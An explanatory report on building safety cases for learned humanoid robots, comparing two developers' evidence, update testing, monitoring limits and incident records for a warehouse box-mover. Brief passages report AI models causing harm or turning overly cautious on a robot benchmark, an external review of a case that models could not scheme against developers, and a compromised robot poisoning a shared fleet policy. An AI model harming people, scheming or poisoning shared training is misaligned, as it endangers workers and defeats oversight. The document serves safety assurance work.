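SACE, from the University of York, covers the whole system and splits the top claim into safety within the operating conditions and safety outside them. If someone props open a loading door and the box-mover walks out into a rainy yard, it has to recognise that it has left its operating conditions and stay safe both on the way out and once outside. The manufacturer also has to justify its confidence at marked points in the argument, such as the claim that its list of hazards is complete.

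York's older method, AMLAS, covers a single learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The people who verify the component must work independently of its developers and hide their test data from them. The method is mainly for networks that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, such as person detectors, and it roughly fits a policy that imitates recordings. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case that applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking.

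A simulation-first developer could start from *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025). The paper treats the simulator as a source of data, which must be as relevant, accurate, balanced and complete as a dataset. In its example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of runs and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 random runs, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time and spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones. The verification plan also has a separate team start the vehicle close to an obstacle. In 250 such runs, success fell to 57.6% and time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed both requirements.

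Even the developers' own results were weaker than they looked. An observed rate of 60.2% over 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of 57%, and an average of 15.9 steps doesn't show that every run stayed below 20. The formulas for the mathematical check also swap the codes for "goal" and "collision", so as printed they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of runs. The reported results suggest that this is only an error in the text, but a safety case for a humanoid would contain far more formulas and so more chances for such errors.

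UL 4600 is an American standard for judging safety cases. ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes its scope as vehicles that operate without human supervision, so a humanoid maker would use it as a checklist. The standard doesn't prescribe what a case should look like (*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*) or set pass/fail criteria (The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*). A manufacturer could therefore write a well-organised case for a target that is far too lenient, so the assessor has to judge the target as well as the argument.

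Some researchers want the safety case to cover more than engineering. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a whole-system argument. *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy, 2026) recommends this argument for industrial robots because it combines ethics, system safety and AI assurance. For the box-mover, the ethical part might cover whether workers accept a new risk when the main benefit is saving their employer money.

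For large robot models, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) offers reusable argument templates, developed with a vision-language-action model that drives a car. A humanoid developer would have to add arguments about balance and about stopping without a fall.

### Two cases for the box-mover

Suppose two developers sell the same box-moving robot for the same warehouse. The robot has a person detector and a controller that stops it and sits it down. The simulation-first developer trained all the networks in a simulator. The data-driven developer trained the box handling and the person detector on recordings, and bought balance and stopping controllers that a supplier had trained in simulation. All figures in both tables are invented for illustration.

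**Simulation-first developer**

| Claim | Evidence available (illustrative) | Weakest assumption | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 100 falls in 10 million simulated bumps; simulated and real robots agreed in 285 of 300 matched shoves | The simulator is right about a hard shove on a wet floor with a sensor delay | Real shoves in a harness under that combination |
| Person detection | 40 people missed in 2 million rendered encounters | Rendered workers look and move like real ones | Staged encounters in the warehouse, with people crouching and in glare |
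| Contact force | Force within the limit in 99.9% of 100,000 simulated contacts | The simulated body yields like a real one | Blows to an instrumented dummy, with and without a box |
| Safe stop | 20 falls in 1 million simulated stops; none in 300 real ones | The simulated motors respond like warm, worn ones | 3,000 real stops, many late in a shift |
| Task errors | 5 dangerous errors in 50,000 simulated box moves | The engineers thought of every important hazard | Trials in which outsiders choose the objects and the instructions |

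**Data-driven developer**

| Claim | Evidence available (illustrative) | Weakest assumption | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 12 falls in 40,000 hours behind barriers; one fall in 300 harness shoves | A robot that nobody bumps is a good guide to one among people | Harness shoves on a wet floor with a sensor delay |
| Person detection | 20 people missed in 200,000 recorded encounters | The people who labelled the recordings overlooked nobody | Staged encounters with postures that are rare in the recordings |
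| Contact force | 400 contacts with shelves and boxes, with forces estimated from motor currents | The estimate also holds for a blow to a person | Blows to an instrumented dummy, with and without a box |
| Safe stop | 2 falls in 12,000 stops at customers' sites | Those stops were as difficult as stops near people | Stops in mid-stride with a 10 kg box |
| Task errors | 4 dangerous errors in 30,000 real box moves | Staff noticed and reported every dangerous error | Staged hazards that the recordings lack, such as a leaking bottle of bleach |

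A safety case also has to combine the branches. Suppose each robot stops for someone ten times an hour and one fall in 50 hits a person (both figures are illustrative). The data-driven developer's robot fell twice in 12,000 stops, which gives one fall every 600 hours and one hit every 30,000 hours. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as one hit every 9,500 hours. The top claim allows one dangerous event in a million hours, so the case fails on this branch alone, even with a better person detector.

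The simulation-first developer's result depends much more on how far the assessor trusts the simulator. One fall in 50,000 simulated stops means one hit every 250,000 hours, which is better but still not good enough. If the assessor accepts only the 300 real stops, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one hit every 500 hours. The data-driven figures vary less, but they may be too favourable because they come from stops with nobody nearby.

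An unfinished safety case can still support a decision about the next stage of work. The coding-agent case was written to help decide whether to fund more work, and its only claim is that the agent could become safe enough once certain controls and evidence exist. Both robot developers could likewise use their unfinished cases to justify a trial behind barriers.

### Why task errors are the hardest branch

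The first four claims concern quantities that engineers can measure, such as force or distance, but task errors are open-ended. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is told to clean a kitchen and mixes bleach with ammonia. Turning off a building's electricity can be safe during scheduled maintenance and dangerous at any other time.

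*LEASH* (2026) tested six large AI models that control robots on a benchmark of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. The rate of harm ranged from 9% for the best model to 77% for the worst. These figures apply to the benchmark's tasks, so they can't replace the error rate in a particular warehouse. They show that the rate of harm depends heavily on the choice of model, and that a developer can't assume a capable model will also be careful. Some models became overly cautious when people were present.

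One way to fill this branch is to start from what needs protection. In *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) list everything that could be harmed, then how it could be exposed, and then the events that could lead to harm. In their example, a humanoid puts a can on a table in a kindergarten, and a running child could bump the table and knock the can off. They turn this into a rule that objects must stand at least 10 cm from the edge, and propose generating thousands of simulated scenes labelled as safe or unsafe.

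The method has no reported test results yet. It would suit developers who rely on simulation and those who rely on real-world data, since the latter could stage the same scenes with real cans. However, it covers only the hazards that somebody lists.

Demonstrations are a poor substitute for error rates. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the company's model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. This shows that a general model can do this, but the person-detection branch of the safety case still needs a measure of how often the model fails.

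### What survives a software update

As an illustrative change, both developers now retrain the box-handling policy so that the robot turns 30% faster with a box. They leave the person detector and the balance and stopping controllers unchanged.

| Evidence | Does it survive? | Simulation-first developer repeats | Data-driven developer repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor and floor measurements | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |
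| Balance | Not for turns | Simulated bumps during turns, then a sample in a harness | Harness shoves during turns |
| Person detection | Mostly, but faster turns blur the images | Rendered encounters with more blur, then a staged sample | New recordings made during fast turns |
| Contact force | Only if a separate limiter caps the speed of the arms and body | Otherwise, the dummy tests | Otherwise, the dummy tests |
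| Safe stop | Not for turns | Simulated stops during turns, then real ones | Real stops during turns |
| Task errors | No | The full set of simulated moves and the staged hazards | A new series of real moves and the staged hazards |

The stopping controller needs new tests even though it is unchanged, because it now has to take over while the robot is turning faster. If the developers had retrained the balance network instead, almost none of the existing evidence would still be valid except the basic measurements and the tests of the detector on stored images.

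Engineers can work out most of this table automatically if every test result lists the software, hardware and operating conditions it depends on. When the box-handling policy is updated, every result that depends on that policy is then flagged. The same applies when a company installs its policy on a different robot. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* points to a mismatch between robot standards, which increasingly tie safety to one application, and developers' advertising of models that work on any robot.

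### Regression tests and staged release

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. The simulation-first developer can run the old and new policies through the same ten million bumps and list every bump that makes the robot fall only under the new policy. Comparing only the total number of falls would hide these new falls if the update prevented more than it caused. The comparison should also include new bumps each time, because developers who see the same test set every week will gradually tune the policy to pass it.

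The data-driven developer can recheck its person detector on stored recordings, but not its box handling. It can test box handling in a world model, after checking that the model's predictions hold for faster turns, in a physics simulation it builds itself, or on hardware.

A developer with a large fleet can also use what Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment. The new version runs on working robots and receives their sensor readings, but the old version controls the motors. Engineers then study where the two disagree. This works well for testing a person detector but provides little evidence about balance, because the robot never takes the step that the new version would have chosen.

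After these tests, both developers can release the update in stages. The table assumes eight hours of work every day.

| Stage (illustrative) | Robot-hours | What a record without falls would show |
|---|---|---|
| 10 robots behind barriers for a week | 560 | Less than one fall per 190 hours |
| 100 robots behind barriers for two weeks | 11,200 | Less than one fall per 3,700 hours |
| 1,000 robots for four weeks | 224,000 | Less than one fall per 75,000 hours |

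Suppose the update makes each robot fall once every 1,000 hours. If all 1,000 robots receive it at once, they would fall eight times a day, or 16 times in the two days the company takes to find the cause. If only 100 robots had it, they would fall once or twice in that time, all behind barriers. The problem would probably not show up in the first stage, because there is a 57% chance that none of the ten robots falls during the week.

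Staged release therefore limits the damage from a bad update, but it takes seven weeks here. A company that updates its robots every week would have to limit most updates to changes that don't affect safety, and combine the rest into a few larger releases a year.

### Monitoring and limits for withdrawal

SACE covers only the time before deployment. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues require developers to monitor the assumptions behind a learned component, have a response ready if one fails, and log the component's errors. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which would not include business figures such as boxes moved per hour. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) separates leading indicators, such as pedestrians missed by a single sensor, from lagging ones, such as collisions. Leading indicators matter most for a humanoid because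 they can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

Each indicator should test an assumption in the safety case and have limits that the manufacturer sets before release. For a trial fleet that makes 6,000 stops a day, they might look like this:

| Indicator | Assumption in the case | Investigate (illustrative) | Withdraw (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People detected too late or not at all | 1 in 10,000 encounters | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
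| Falls during stops | 1 in 6,000 stops | 3 in a day | 5 in a day |
| Contact with a person | Force stays within the limit | Any contact | Any contact above the limit |
| Time on wet floors | 2% | 4% at one site | 10% at one site |

If the robots fall as often as the case assumes, they average one fall a day and reach the limit of five in a day by chance about once in nine months. If an update triples the rate, the chance of reaching the limit rises to 18% a day, so the company would typically notice within a week. A lower limit would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

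The robots' own logs can't supply every indicator. When the detector misses a person, the log has no entry for that person, so the manufacturer needs a second source, such as ceiling cameras, to count misses.

The response to a safety problem should match its cause. A wet floor is a reason to stop work at one site, while a sharp rise in falls after an update is a reason to return the whole fleet to the previous version. A contact above the force limit should stop every robot with the same hardware and software until engineers know why it happened.

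### Incident reports and records

Kolhar recommends recording, labelling and reviewing every human intervention as a possible sign of weakness in the policy. An incident report for the box-mover should also contain the software version, sensor readings from the half minute before and after, the positions of the people nearby, the state of the floor and any contact force. Near misses should be recorded in the same system, since there will be many more of them than injuries.

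According to UL, the third edition of UL 4600 added requirements for behaviour after an incident. These are particularly important for humanoids, because a robot that has fallen on someone and automatically tries to get up might push off that person's chest.

After a report of a fall, the simulation-first developer can recreate the fall in its simulator. If the simulated robot stays upright, the simulator is missing something, and the developer should recheck earlier results that relied on it. The data-driven developer can add the incident to its training data, but should reserve some incidents for testing.

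Investigators can only do this work if the right records still exist. The manufacturer, the warehouse owner and an outside assessor have different interests, so it makes sense to divide the records among them:

| Record | Who should hold it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robot logs | Manufacturer, with a copy for the warehouse owner | Either could face blame for an accident |
| Floor conditions, staffing and local incidents | Warehouse owner, with access for the manufacturer | They show whether the operating conditions still hold |
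| Simulator version, settings and random seeds | Simulation-first developer and balance supplier, with sealed copies for the assessor | A new physics engine may not reproduce an old fall |
| Training recordings and a list of deletions | Data-driven developer, with a digital fingerprint for the assessor | The fingerprint reveals later changes |
| Every released network | Manufacturer, with a copy held by a third party | The manufacturer may go out of business |
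| Hidden tests | Assessor | The developer can't train on them |

The data-driven developer needs a contract that lets it see its balance supplier's simulator records, because without them it can't explain a fall to an investigator. Privacy can also limit what data the developer can keep. If a worker asks it to delete a video, it should record what kind of scene the video showed, so that an assessor can still tell what the training covered.

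Fleets that learn together need further protection. Kolhar warns that a compromised robot could feed manipulated data into a shared policy and suggests cryptographic checks on where each update came from.

### Does a safety case only collect supporting evidence?

The people who write a safety case usually want to sell the robot. They start from the claim that it is safe and then look for evidence, which makes it easy to dismiss a fall as a faulty test or to stop testing after a good result. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias and difficulty in expressing uncertainty among the main criticisms of safety cases. Running many simulations makes it easier to report only the best results, and a developer who relies on real-world data can do much the same by choosing which recordings count as relevant.

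The usual reply is independent challenge, and some evidence suggests it works. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its AI models could not scheme against their developers, and found substantial new concerns that affected how far the case applied. That case concerned software, but the incentives are the same for a robot. In the delivery-vehicle example, the tests that exposed the problem also came from a team that had not built the policy.

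Sources differ on how independent the challengers must be. UL 4600 allows the independent assessor to be an employee of the company, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Hawkins and colleagues want independence to increase with the danger, up to an assessor from a separate organisation. An employee whose manager has promised a launch date seems too weak a check on a 66 kg robot that can fall on people.

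The challengers should also be able to choose their own test conditions, see failed and abandoned tests, and block a release. For the box-mover, the developer could commit to its pass criteria before outsiders pick 100 shoves, objects and instructions. Every fall or dangerous error would be recorded in the safety case as a defeater, and only the outsiders could mark it as resolved.
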